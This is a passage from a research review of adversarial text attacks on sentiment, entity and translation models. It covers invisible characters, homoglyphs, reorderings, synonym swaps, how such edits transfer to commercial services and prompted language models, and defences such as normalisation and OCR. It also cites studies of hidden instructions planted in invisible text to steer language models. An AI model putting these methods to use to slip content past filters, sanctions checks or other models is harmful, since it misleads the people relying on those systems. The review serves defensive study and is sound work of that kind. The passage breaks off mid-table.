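These results suggest that a language model can write edits that look natural and keep the label. The success rate is far below the 89.8% that TextFooler reached on MR with its original constraints, but LLM-Attack did better on longer texts, with 53.7% on IMDB. The human evidence is thin, however, since the evaluators' percentages are all consistent with just 46 texts, each judged by both people. ChatGLM-Pro is also an old model, and a current one would probably suggest better synonyms.

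*Q-FAKER* (2025) reports that its model-written sentences preserved meaning and looked more natural than those of other attacks. Four people judged the sentences, which came from tasks such as toxic text detection, so this is only indirect evidence about sentiment analysis.

An edit can also sound natural but change the meaning. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), linguists compared two edited versions of 199 texts and answered separate questions about meaning and authenticity. In an example from their instructions, replacing "destroy" with "save" sounds more natural than replacing it with "knock" but reverses the meaning, which is why the questions need to be separate.

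### VIPER: readable but visibly altered

VIPER, the attack in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, falls between a misspelling and an invisible edit. It replaces each character with a fixed probability and chooses the lookalike in one of three ways:

- by comparing images of the characters
- by matching their Unicode descriptions, so that "à" can replace "a"
- from a hand-picked list with one accented version of each letter

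Six university employees and students with native or near-native English tried to recover the original sentences. They recovered 75% of the sentences with hand-picked accents exactly and copied 72.5% of unedited sentences exactly, so the accents made little difference. When VIPER replaced characters with a probability of 80%, people still recovered at least 93% of the characters on average with each of the three methods. Models' performance fell by up to 82% on tasks that included grammatical tagging and detecting toxic comments.

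People who can recover a sentence can presumably also label its sentiment, so this is good evidence that the edits preserve the label. It doesn't show that the edits go unnoticed, because participants knew they were restoring altered text, and a sentence with accents on most of its letters is obviously unusual. VIPER would therefore suit an attacker who only needs people to understand a message, such as someone trying to get insults past a filter, but not one who wants a fake review to look ordinary.

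Meaning is harder to preserve for names than for sentiment because changing a single letter can change which person is named. The image-based method can replace h with b, which would turn "Rohin" into "Robin", so a reader would see the wrong person's name. Numbers were also particularly hard to recover.

### Are encoding perturbations imperceptible?

Boucher and colleagues call an edit imperceptible if it displays identically or if an average reader would miss it.

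No human study is needed to answer the three questions when the altered text looks identical to the original. If software displays "Madrid" with a zero-width space exactly as it displays "Madrid", readers can't tell the two apart, have no reason to be suspicious, and will give both the same tags. Whether the software does display them identically still has to be checked.

The claim about average readers needs evidence from people, but *Bad Characters* reports no test with readers. Boucher and colleagues instead took their homoglyphs from a Unicode table and used one font, Unifont, to determine which characters are visible. They suggest that a computer-vision model or a limit on pixel differences could replace human judgement.

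In one experiment, *ShamFinder* (2019), a study of lookalike web addresses, tested how people judge single letters by having 28 participants rate 30 pairs from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing"). The pairs were drawn in Unifont and came from Unicode's longer list of confusable characters. The median rating was 4, but the average was lower, and participants often rated some supposed lookalikes of "u" and "y" very distinct. Boucher and colleagues used Unicode's stricter list, so their homoglyphs should look more alike than these.

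Another *ShamFinder* experiment shows that people can be sensitive to small differences between letters. On a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, pairs that differed in four pixels had an average rating of 3.57, while those that differed in five averaged 2.57. A pixel limit could work, but only if researchers set it using human ratings, and the right limit may vary with the font and size. The participants compared two letters directly, which is a harder test for an attacker than hiding one odd letter in a sentence.

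### Fonts, copied text and screen readers

An unusual font can expose a homoglyph. If a decorative font contains only Latin letters, software has to take the Cyrillic а in "Madrid" from another font or show a placeholder. Either could make the letter stand out, and a reader might suspect an attack or a font problem. The font would not change the tags. Even in a common font, a poor lookalike may stand out. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) shows a character listed as a homoglyph of the digit 7 that looks quite different from it.

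Two ordinary letters can also look like one. In many sans-serif fonts, "rn" resembles "m", so "charrning" may pass for "charming". Boucher and colleagues mention this pair but don't include such sequences in their four classes of edit. The same string could count as imperceptible in a small sans-serif font and as a plain misspelling in a font with wider spacing.

Invisible characters can also change how text looks. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner, one of the three invisible characters Boucher and colleagues used, prevents neighbouring letters from joining. In a font that draws "fi" as a single shape, putting this character between the "f" and "i" of "film" could separate them. The effect would be slight in English but much more obvious in Arabic, where most letters connect.

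*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of Unicode's control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Only 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, and even these may show up in some browsers or editors, according to the paper. An attacker therefore needs to choose characters that have no visible effect in the reader's software.

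Copying text usually strips out a deletion attack, so the model receives the normal word and the reader notices nothing. Boucher notes that some PDF viewers also remove invisible characters before displaying a page. But software that doesn't apply the backspace may show the reader "Madxrid".

Screen readers, which turn text into speech, work from stored characters, as language models do, so an edit that is invisible on a screen might change what a listener hears. A homoglyph or reordering inside "Madrid" could make the word sound strange, depending on how the software handles unusual characters. *Bad Characters* doesn't discuss screen readers, and its definition covers only visual appearance, so an edit can meet the definition and still be obvious to a blind user.

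### Comparing visible and invisible attacks

Boucher and colleagues compared their four classes of encoding edit with five visible attacks: TextBugger, DeepWordBug, PWWS, the genetic attack and its faster version. All attacked the same RoBERTa model on textual entailment. With a budget of ten, the encoding attacks succeeded about as often as the visible ones.

Replacing ten words would change half of a 20-word sentence, while inserting ten zero-width spaces would usually leave it looking the same. The encoding attacks achieved similar success with much less visible change, which is an advantage if readers will see the text.

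This comparison doesn't show which kind of attack works better on names or sentiment. The attacks were untargeted and entailment has only three labels, whereas an attack on a tagger may need to make it assign one chosen type to one chosen name. The results also depend on the model, since invisible characters worked against the entailment model but had no effect on the NER and emotion models. At least one of the four classes of attack would therefore do much worse on those two models.

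The success rates also don't account for whether people would keep the original label. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, about 18% of the edits made by PWWS and 6% of those made by the faster genetic attack reversed the sentiment, on the same assumptions as above. If something similar happens on entailment, some of the visible attacks' successes are not model errors. Correcting for this would lower the visible attacks' success rates, but not the rate for zero-width characters where the text displays identically.

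## Whether an attack made for one model works on another

When an attacker prepares an edited text on one model to use against another, the first is called the source model.

### What a transfer rate divides by

The usual transfer rate counts only inputs that have already fooled the source model:

transfer rate = inputs that fool both models / inputs that fool the source model

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how often attacks transfer between models in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, randomly selected 500 of the edited texts that fooled the attacked model, and counted how many another model also misclassified.

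The transfer rate counts only texts that fool the source model, so a weak attack can have a high transfer rate. Suppose attack A fools the source on 800 of 1,000 texts and the victim on 320 of those 800, while attack B fools the source on 100 of the 1,000 and the victim on 60 of those 100. B has the higher transfer rate, 60% against 40%, but A produces more than five times as many texts that fool both models.

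The rate can also include errors that the edits did not cause. If the victim mislabelled 80 of A's 800 texts before the edits and still mislabels them afterwards, the edits caused only 240 errors among the other 720 texts, or 33%.

Some victims are also easier to fool than others, so Yuan and colleagues measured a base rate for each one. They trained two copies of the victim from different random starting points, attacked one copy and tested the inputs on the other. The share that fooled it is the base rate. In their example, a source's inputs fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50%, but the base rates are 90% and 60%, so the inputs fall 20 points short on A and only 10 on B.

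### Carrying over an input or repeating the search

The targeted success rates for named entity recognition and emotion classification in *Bad Characters* come from running a new search against each model. Boucher and colleagues write that an attacker can do this "without any assumptions about the underlying model". That is true of the method, but the search still needs hundreds of queries to that model. The success rates therefore measure how well the same method works on different models, and don't show that a text made for one model would fool another that the attacker has never queried.

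The attack in *Fall of Giants* needs no search because it follows a fixed rule. It inserts zero-width characters into negative words wherever they occur, so the edited text is the same for every target model. Universal triggers also transfer to some extent. Triggers built for an LSTM in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%.

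### The argument from shared tokenization

Encoding perturbations should plausibly transfer between models better than word substitutions. A word substitution exploits the way one model has learned to respond to a particular word, and another model may have learned to respond differently. An encoding perturbation takes effect earlier, when the tokenizer splits the text. Many models use similar tokenizers, so if one splits a name into meaningless pieces, another should too.

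Tokenizers often treat unusual characters differently from one another, contrary to what the argument assumes. Zero-width characters broke the translation model in *Bad Characters* but had no effect on the BERT tagger or the emotion model, whose tokenizers delete them. An input that relies on these characters therefore can't transfer from the translation model to the tagger. Attacks that use homoglyphs are more likely to transfer because that cleaning step doesn't remove them.

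It also assumes that broken tokens lead to a wrong answer. *Fall of Giants* tests this on six sentiment classifiers trained on the same collection of tweets. Each classifier labelled the same set of about 75,000 negative tweets, first unedited and then with zero-width characters added to the negative words. VaderSentiment, a free sentiment tool, identified those words. One version of the attack put a single character in the middle of each negative word, and the other put one between every pair of letters. The table shows how many tweets each classifier labelled positive.

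| Classifier | Unknown items | Unedited | One character per word | One between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, characters | discarded | 12.1% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Linear, words | discarded | 14.9% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Recurrent network, characters | discarded | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Recurrent network, characters | marked "unknown" | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Recurrent network, words | discarded | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
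| Recurrent network, words | marked "unknown" | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

All the models had the same training data and edited tweets, but their error rates rose by anywhere from zero to about 31 percentage points. The attack did not work on the network that reads characters and discards unknown ones. Its error rate fell slightly, probably because the program that inserted the characters also split the tweets into words and rejoined them, which may have changed other details. Error rates rose most for the networks that read whole words, but these still labelled over 60% of the tweets negative without the words that VaderSentiment had marked, because the rest of a tweet often indicates its sentiment.

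Word substitutions tend to exploit weaknesses that models share, because models trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Experiments by Yuan and colleagues show how effectively an attacker can exploit these shared weaknesses.

### Encoding perturbations on commercial services

Boucher and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between Google's and Microsoft's translation services. For each service, they made adversarial versions of 20 sentences, with limits ranging from zero to five edits, and then ran them on the other service. To save money, they kept inputs under 50 characters and stopped the search after three rounds instead of ten. The inputs "appeared to be meaningfully effective" on the other service, and the researchers concluded that imperceptible adversarial examples can transfer between models.

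This is evidence of transfer, but it is limited. Twenty sentences give only a rough estimate. If 14 had transferred, the 95% confidence interval for the transfer rate would run from about 48% to 85%. The paper reports a drop in BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, but no transfer rate. The attacks were also untargeted, and a translation can get worse in many ways, whereas a sentiment label either changes or stays the same.

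The test also lacks a comparison with random edits, which Boucher found often fool an undefended classifier on the first or second try. If random edits also damage translations, the inputs may have worked on both services simply because both handle odd characters badly, and the search on the first service may have contributed nothing. The inputs would still be useful to an attacker, but the result would be weak evidence that carefully chosen edits made for one service work on another.

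*Fall of Giants* covers more services and includes sentiment analysis. It started with 1,430 hateful tweets, kept the 1,094 in which VaderSentiment found a negative word, and sent the same edited tweets to every service. It calls this a transferable attack because VaderSentiment was the source model. The table gives the median negativity score from each company's sentiment service in 2021.

| Service | Unedited | One character per negative word | One between all letters |
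|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The attack therefore transferred to three of the four services without any queries to guide it. But medians don't show how many tweets changed label, so these figures can't be converted into a transfer rate.

Other services from the same companies reacted differently to the same tweets. The median score from Google's toxicity detector fell only from 0.95 to 0.83, and Microsoft's fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Amazon's translator, unlike its sentiment service, was slightly vulnerable to tweets with a character between all the letters. An attacker who has fooled one of a company's services therefore can't assume that its other services clean or split text in the same way.

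IBM's Tone Analyzer, which returned a list of emotions and other tones, is the closest of the 12 services to an emotion classifier. The similarity between its lists for the original and edited tweets was the number of shared tones divided by the number of distinct tones across both lists. The median similarity was 0.5 with one character inserted per negative word and 0.33 with one inserted between all letters, although about 40% of the tweets were unaffected. Of the 12 services, 11 were vulnerable to some degree. The companies learned of the attack before publication and may have changed their input cleaning since.

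### Word substitutions and shared training data

There is much more evidence on word substitutions, although the largest study dates from 2020. Yuan and colleagues compared 63 classifiers, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, and recurrent and convolutional networks that read words, characters or both. They tested the PWWS and genetic attacks on MR (film-review sentences) and AG News (news items sorted by topic). The table shows the average transfer rates for PWWS on AG News. "BERT family" covers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

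| Made for | Tested on LSTM | Tested on convolutional network | Tested on BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial inputs made for the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the BERT family spreads its attention over more of the text, so changing a few words has less effect. An attacker who knows nothing about the target model would do better to start from a BERT-like model than from an older network.

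The researchers then varied one feature of the source model at a time and measured how far transfer fell below the victim's base rate. With PWWS on film reviews, transfer fell by an average of 28.5 percentage points when the source model split text into tokens differently, 14.5 when it had a different architecture, 11.4 when it used different word vectors and 4.5 when it had a different number of layers. The genetic attack produced the same ranking, but every loss was under five points. Tokenization therefore matters a good deal for word substitutions too. This weakens the argument for encoding perturbations, which relies on a contrast between the two kinds of attack.

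Yuan and colleagues also turned their attacks into general rules for replacing words. They ranked the rules by how much each replacement shifted six models' average scores over the training data. To attack a new text, they applied the highest-ranking rules, changing up to 30% of the words, without querying the victim model. On film reviews, this succeeded 87.7% of the time on average across all 63 models, compared with 92.0% for PWWS, which used about 98 queries per sentence. The gap was wider against BERT, where the rules succeeded 58.3% of the time and PWWS 78.5%.

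Some of these rules exploit accidental patterns in the training data. One replaces "flaws" with "flaw" in positive reviews. The two words mean the same thing, but in the training data "flaws" was associated with positive reviews and "flaw" mostly with negative ones. The researchers built a second set of rules from such word counts, without using a model, and these succeeded on 79.0% of the film reviews on average and on 45.1% against BERT. A substitution that exploits the training data will tend to work on any model trained on the same data, but it may fail on a model trained on different data. A real attacker often doesn't know what data the target model was trained on.

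Other rules change what the text means to a reader. Replacing "average" with "mediocre", for example, makes a review sound more negative, so some of the apparent transfer may be label shift, where the edit changes the correct answer. Every good model will change its prediction after such an edit, so label shift is a particular problem in studies of transfer.

### SEP-Attack and ten tries per text

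SEP-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, gets ten tries at the victim and prepares its texts on four substitute models. When the victim is BERT, for instance, the substitutes are ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. For a text X with correct label y, the attack tries to lower this score:

δ = Σₙ wₙ × (Mₙ(X, y) − the largest Mₙ(X, y′) for any other label y′)

Mₙ(X, y) is the probability that substitute n gives to label y, and wₙ is that substitute's weight. Suppose there are two labels, and after an edit two substitutes give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their margins are then 0.8 and −0.2. With weights of 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.2. With weights of 0.2 and 1, it is −0.04, and the same edit looks like a success. Which edit scores best can therefore depend on the weights. Since the attacker doesn't know which substitute most resembles the victim, SEP-Attack uses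 four sets of weights chosen to differ from one another.

The attack edits the text ten times for each set of weights, which gives 40 candidates. It then favors candidates that stay adversarial when it swaps one or more of the new words for close synonyms. The idea is that an edit that works only in one exact wording probably exploits a quirk of the substitute models. This check added little, raising the success rate against BERT from 92.7% to 93.0% on Yelp reviews and from 58.4% to 58.8% on news topics.

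The main tests used 500 texts from each dataset. The last column shows how well Yuan and colleagues' replacement rules worked against BERT in the same tests.

| Data | SEP-Attack on BERT | SEP-Attack on LSTM | SEP-Attack on convolutional network | Replacement rules on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 78.5% | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 93.6% | 82.9% | 42.7% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 25.9% |
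| AG News | 58.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 22.4% |

These are not transfer rates in the sense used by Yuan and colleagues. They are percentages of all the texts that the victim had labelled correctly, whether or not the edits fooled the substitutes, and an attack succeeds if any of its ten candidates works. With a success rate of 70%, the average candidate could have worked on anywhere from 7% of the texts, if each succeeded on different ones, to 70%, if all ten succeeded on the same ones. Liu and colleagues' headline figures don't show where in that range the average falls.

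The ten tries mainly help an attacker who can test each candidate on the victim model, because only one has to work. An attacker who must post a review without seeing the classifier's output would have to publish ten nearly identical reviews or guess which candidate is best, so the relevant figure in that case is the success rate of a single candidate.

Two details in the paper call for some caution. BERT's accuracy on MR before the attack was 96.7%, about ten points above its accuracy in other studies, so some of the test sentences may have been in the training data. A comparison of different versions of the attack also lists 99.1% for Yelp, but the main results list 93.0%. The main result for IMDB is 99.1%, so this is probably a copying error.

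Liu and colleagues also attacked two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews. SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google's service and 64.1% against Alibaba's. The best rival attacks, with 100 queries each, reached 37.1% and 59.8%. With so few reviews, SEP-Attack's lead on Alibaba's service is too small to mean much, but its lead on Google's is convincing. Word substitutions prepared on other models can fool a commercial sentiment service, at least if the attacker gets ten tries. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes adding invisible characters or homoglyphs when synonym swaps prepared on other sentiment models fail, which would combine word-level and character-level attacks.

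No experiment described here tests encoding perturbations and word substitutions on the same texts with the same source and victim models, so we can't fairly compare how well they transfer. The most likely pattern is that encoding perturbations transfer very well between systems that process characters the same way, but not at all to a victim that removes the perturbations, while word substitutions transfer moderately well between models trained on similar data.

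### Does a chosen label transfer?

An input made for one model can cause an error on another without producing the label the attacker wanted. Of the work described so far, only Wang and colleagues' T3 tests this directly on sentiment. When the attacker prepared the added sentences on a different model, the target model gave the opposite star rating less often than it made errors of any kind, though errors BERT already made before the attack may account for much of the gap.

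There appears to be no direct test of whether targeted attacks using encoding perturbations or word substitutions transfer between models on sentiment with three or more labels, and none at all on named entities. Boucher and colleagues ran their targeted attacks separately on each model. Yuan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. The six classifiers in *Fall of Giants* had only two labels, so every error produced the label the attacker wanted. *Fall of Giants* states that its attack can make a class less likely but can't choose the class that replaces it.

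An attack that aims for a particular wrong label probably transfers less well than one that accepts any wrong label. Breaking up the word "furious" removes evidence of anger, but the model must then predict another emotion from the remaining text, and two models may predict different ones. With names, an attack that only has to remove a tag may transfer better than one that has to change it to a particular type. A tagger that no longer recognises a listed person's name is less likely to tag any name there, whereas turning a person into an organisation requires both taggers to make the same error. This is a conjecture that an experiment could easily check.

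An experiment on whether a targeted attack transfers would report two rates, one for errors and one for the label the attacker chose. Suppose 100 angry messages have been edited so that an emotion classifier labels them as joy, and a second classifier labelled all the originals correctly. If the second classifier now gets 60 wrong and labels 25 of those as joy, the error transfers at a rate of 60% and the chosen label at 25%. If the 60 errors had been spread evenly over the five other emotions it can choose, only 12 would have been joy. The chosen label would therefore have transferred to some extent, but much less reliably than the error. A fair test would also compare these rates with those for edits aimed at other emotions, because the second classifier may favour joy whenever it is unsure.

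### Prompted language models and word substitutions

Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues compared both families on a prompted model in an early study, *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024). They asked ChatGPT to label reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and edited one word in each. On Amazon reviews, the success rate was 36.4% for synonyms, 24.0% for homoglyphs and 12.7% for typing errors. On film-review sentences, it was 52.0% for synonyms, 12.9% for homoglyphs and 19.4% for typing errors. In one case, replacing "a fabric of complex ideas" with "a cloth of complex ideas" changed the label from positive to neutral.

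The film-review figures are doubtful because the paper reports using 1,101 sentences, but accuracies of 61.29% and 38.71% are impossible with that number. All the reported accuracies fit a sample of 31. Ouyang and colleagues also note that ChatGPT could answer the same question differently each time, so some labels may have changed for reasons unrelated to the edit. Between June and December 2023, ChatGPT became worse at recognising neutral reviews, which suggests that an input made for one version of a service may not work on the next.

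More recent tests use larger samples. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked prompted versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. These models returned no probabilities, so the attack prompted each one for 20 guesses at the label, each with a confidence rating from "lowest" to "highest". It combined the answers into a score for the current label and kept any synonym that lowered it, replacing at most five words. On SST-2, the attack succeeded 19.7% of the time against Llama and 17.9% against Mistral, with about 22 queries per text. Older attacks that used only the label reached at most 9.7% against Llama and 16.1% against Mistral.

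Each search ran on the model it targeted, so this is another case of reusing a method. In one example, the attack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama's answer changed from positive to negative. The edit removes "refreshingly", the clearest word of praise in the sentence, so the new answer is not obviously wrong.

Liu and colleagues did test transfer to prompted models. They prepared texts on their usual substitutes and tried them on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5:

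| Victim | Accuracy on Yelp | SEP-Attack on Yelp | Replacement rules on Yelp | SEP-Attack on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 65.0% | 12.2% | 38.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 72.9% | 22.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 32.3% |

Texts prepared on other models succeeded more than three times as often as a search on Llama itself, but this comparison doesn't show that transfer works better than direct attack. Yelp reviews are longer than the phrases and sentences of SST-2 and leave more room for edits. SEP-Attack could also try several candidates, while Formento and colleagues counted one search. They also required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84.

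The results show that small encoders and older networks can serve as substitutes for a general language model. However, the attacks are clearly less effective when transferred, since SEP-Attack had reached 93.0% against BERT on the same dataset. All three victim models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the loss of effectiveness may well be greater against those.

### Prompted language models and encoding perturbations

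The evidence on encoding perturbations against prompted models is mixed. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted several times as many invisible characters as visible ones, and many models still performed well. The models also coped with text in which nearly every word had its letters shuffled. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to a marked resilience to fragmented tokens. If they are right, the argument from shared tokenization is weakest for these models, because an attacker can fragment the tokens without making the answer wrong. However, a model that withstands heavy noise may still fail when an attacker searches for the most damaging edit.

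Results for homoglyphs, characters that look like other characters, are similar. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, the most popular language models recognise many lookalikes and treat them as the original characters. To find ones that still work, the researchers asked the models about each character and kept those the models failed to recognise. Most of the popular models failed on one lookalike of the digit 7 that people could still read easily. Such a shared weakness could help an attack transfer, but the experiment used exam questions, and one unrecognised digit matters more in a calculation than one odd letter does in a review.

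Models from different companies also process invisible text differently. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) hid instructions in two invisible encodings and collected 8,308 outputs from five models. Which encoding worked depended on the provider, so a hidden message made for one company's model may not work on another's. These attacks were designed to make a model follow an instruction rather than to change its label for a text, but the obstacle to transfer is likely to be similar.

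In the most relevant recent study, *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines that trading systems use to judge the sentiment of news about a company. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the edits used lookalike letters and hidden text, and one manipulation fooled FinBERT 67% of the time and the other 99%. Altering headlines on a single day lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70.

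FinBERT is a fine-tuned encoder, so attack success rates against it can't be assumed to hold for prompted models. Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks also lists GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the affected systems. These systems used the headlines for sentiment analysis or to identify which entity a headline concerned, a task close to named entity recognition. Unlike the other encoding perturbations, hidden text can add whole words that the model reads normally. It doesn't need to disturb the tokenizer, so it could work even on a model that handles broken tokens well.

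*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared a prompted Qwen model with two conventional tools for finding personal data. On text with typing errors, Qwen's F1 was 0.869, against 0.659 for Presidio, which relies on patterns for items such as phone numbers, and 0.522 for spaCy's trained tagger. Qwen also led on text that mixed languages, with 0.817 against 0.731 and 0.660 for the other two tools. These scores measure resistance to ordinary noise, since nobody chose the errors to mislead a particular model. They suggest that misspelled names made to mislead a conventional tagger would often fail to mislead a prompted model, but testing that would require running the same adversarial names on both.

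## What software can detect and undo

A program that checks code points can immediately find a zero-width space inside "Madrid", which no reader can see. Replaced words are harder for a program to detect. A reader may find "a cute story with wondrous acting" slightly odd, but every word in it is ordinary English, and the program has no record of the original words.

Shill and Nandi (2026) measured this difference in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. They edited documents in several ways, ran the same cleaning program on all of them, and compared the results with the originals. They based similarity on how many three-character sequences two texts share.

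| Attack | Similarity before cleaning | Similarity after cleaning | Restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31% |
| Synonyms | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0% |

The study was about detectors of AI-written text, but the cleaning works the same way whatever model processes the text afterward. If the cleaning restores the original text exactly, a sentiment classifier or entity tagger gives the same output as it would have without the attack.

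### Invisible characters and control codes

The simplest remedy is to delete every character on a list of invisible ones, much as BERT's tokenizer does. Characters missing from the list still get through, such as variation selectors in BERT's case. For systems that must keep invisible characters, Boucher suggests adding them to the model's vocabulary. This avoids the unknown token, but an invisible character inside "Madrid" would still break up the name.

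Some languages need zero-width characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) cites two Persian words, one meaning "a letter" and the other "names", that differ only by a zero-width non-joiner. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and without it the first word looks wrong. A tagger trained on text with these characters removed could still learn the altered spelling of "Sri Lanka", but it could not learn to tell the two Persian words apart.

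The same standard has a more careful rule for identifiers such as usernames. It allows joiners only in certain positions, such as between letters that would otherwise connect. A text cleaner with this rule would delete a joiner from "Madrid" and keep the one in "Sri Lanka". It would still miss some invisible joiners, because in Tamil most of the sequences the rule allows look the same with or without the joiner.

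Deleting the control characters in a reordering attack leaves "Mdarid" instead of "Madrid". The program therefore has to work out the display order with the Bidirectional Algorithm and put the letters in that order, as Boucher recommends. Doing this to all text would damage Hebrew and Arabic, which are stored in reading order but displayed from right to left. Copying their displayed letters from left to right would spell every word backwards. A safer program would rearrange only Latin letters that a control character has reversed.

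The program can handle deletions by carrying out each backspace. Boucher suspects that few models have a legitimate use for deletion characters. Carriage returns are an exception, since many Windows files use them at the end of every line.

Carrying out backspaces also gives attackers a new opportunity, because many programs ignore them. If a review contains "not" followed by three backspaces and then "good", the cleaned text is "good", but a reader whose software ignores the backspaces sees "not good". Boucher's alternative, raising a warning, avoids this problem.

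### Look-alike letters

Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of a character to a single form. NFKC, one of the broadest standard procedures for this, also replaces variants such as superscript digits with the plain character. It does not turn a Cyrillic а into a Latin a. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2010), normalisation treats two sequences as equivalent only if they represent the same abstract character, and these are different letters that look alike. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that NFKC had no effect on a homoglyph attack against a detector of AI-written text, so the researchers added a table that replaces common look-alikes with Latin letters.

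In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo warns that Unicode's list of confusable characters, a possible source for such a table, is for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text. About 1,400 of the list's entries map a single character to a Latin letter. By paultendo's count, NFKC already handles about 766 of these and leaves about 613 unchanged. For the other 31, the list and NFKC give different results.

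Shill and Nandi's results support the warning. The full list altered 15% of unedited documents, while their own shorter table of 47 look-alikes altered 3%. The full list also turned a look-alike of capital I into a lowercase l, which would change "Iran" to "lran". It made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing, and the short table did not cause this increase. But the short table lacked the Cyrillic capital І, one of the letters used in the attack, so it restored only 31% of the documents exactly.

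A table that changes every Cyrillic а to a Latin a also damages real Russian words, such as "папа". Boucher solves this by checking each word separately, because writers rarely mix alphabets within a word, even though they often mix languages in a sentence. The program finds the main alphabet of the word and converts only the letters that don't belong to it. This repairs a "Madrid" that contains one Cyrillic letter and leaves "папа" unchanged.

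This check misses a word written entirely in look-alikes. Cyrillic has a match for every letter of "Pope", for example, so an attacker can write the whole word without mixing alphabets. It also misses swaps within one alphabet, such as the capital I that replaces the lowercase l in "paypaI". Some legitimate words also mix alphabets. "TNFα", a protein name, combines Latin and Greek letters, so a biomedical tagger would need an exception for such names.

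The program also needs a rule for words it flags but cannot repair. Discarding them would help a sanctioned person, who could make a name disappear from a payment message by changing one letter. Boucher argues that in many applications the system should stop and raise an alarm. This helps the defender because a Cyrillic letter in an otherwise English name is evidence of tampering, even if nobody knows which letter it replaced.

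### Reading the text from an image

A more general remedy is to render the text as an image and read it with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the model receives roughly what a person would see. Boucher tested this on the English-to-French translation model, using the 500 adversarial sentences the researchers had already made for each class of encoding edit. Software applied the control characters and drew each sentence in the font Unifont. Tesseract, an OCR program fine-tuned on that font, then read the image.

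The OCR defence stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack, and most homoglyph attacks. It also lowered the model's BLEU score on unedited text by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread ordinary sentences. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often, so the defence weakened as their number grew. Some of the success against deletions and reorderings may come from the step that applied the control characters, which a system could use without OCR.

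Boucher did not test the defence on sentiment analysis or named entity recognition. It would probably do little harm on long reviews, where one misread letter rarely matters, but more on names. If the program reads "Rohin" as "Robin", a tagger may still recognise it as a name, but a sanctions check will miss it.

### Training a classifier to resist synonyms

Since software cannot undo a synonym swap, most defences are designed to make the classifier give the original and edited texts the same label. Adversarial training runs an attack on the training texts, adds the edited versions with their original labels, and trains the classifier on the larger set. If an edit has changed a text's correct label, the classifier learns a wrong answer.

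Ahmed and colleagues adversarially trained five Bangla sentiment models on paraphrased texts, on texts translated into English and back, or on the combined output of all their attacks. The combined set reduced the success rate of every attack, but the defender had access to those attacks during training, so this is weak evidence about attacks the defender has never seen. SeqAttack's adversarial training also helped entity taggers, though the attack still caused at least one error in most sentences.

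Synonym encoding replaces every word in a group of synonyms with the same representative before the text reaches the classifier. If "superb", "excellent" and "wondrous" are in one group, the classifier receives the same input for all three, so swapping them has no effect. Choosing the groups is hard because "good" is close to "fine" and "fine" is close to "mediocre", but "good" and "mediocre" don't belong together. Larger groups leave the attacker fewer substitutions but remove distinctions that the classifier needs.

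In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) compared these defences on IMDB with interval bounds and their own growth-bound-matrix method. The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM that reads each review in both directions. The particle-swarm attack is another search that improves a population of edited texts.

| Defence | Unedited | Under PWWS | Under the genetic attack | Under the particle-swarm attack |
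|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
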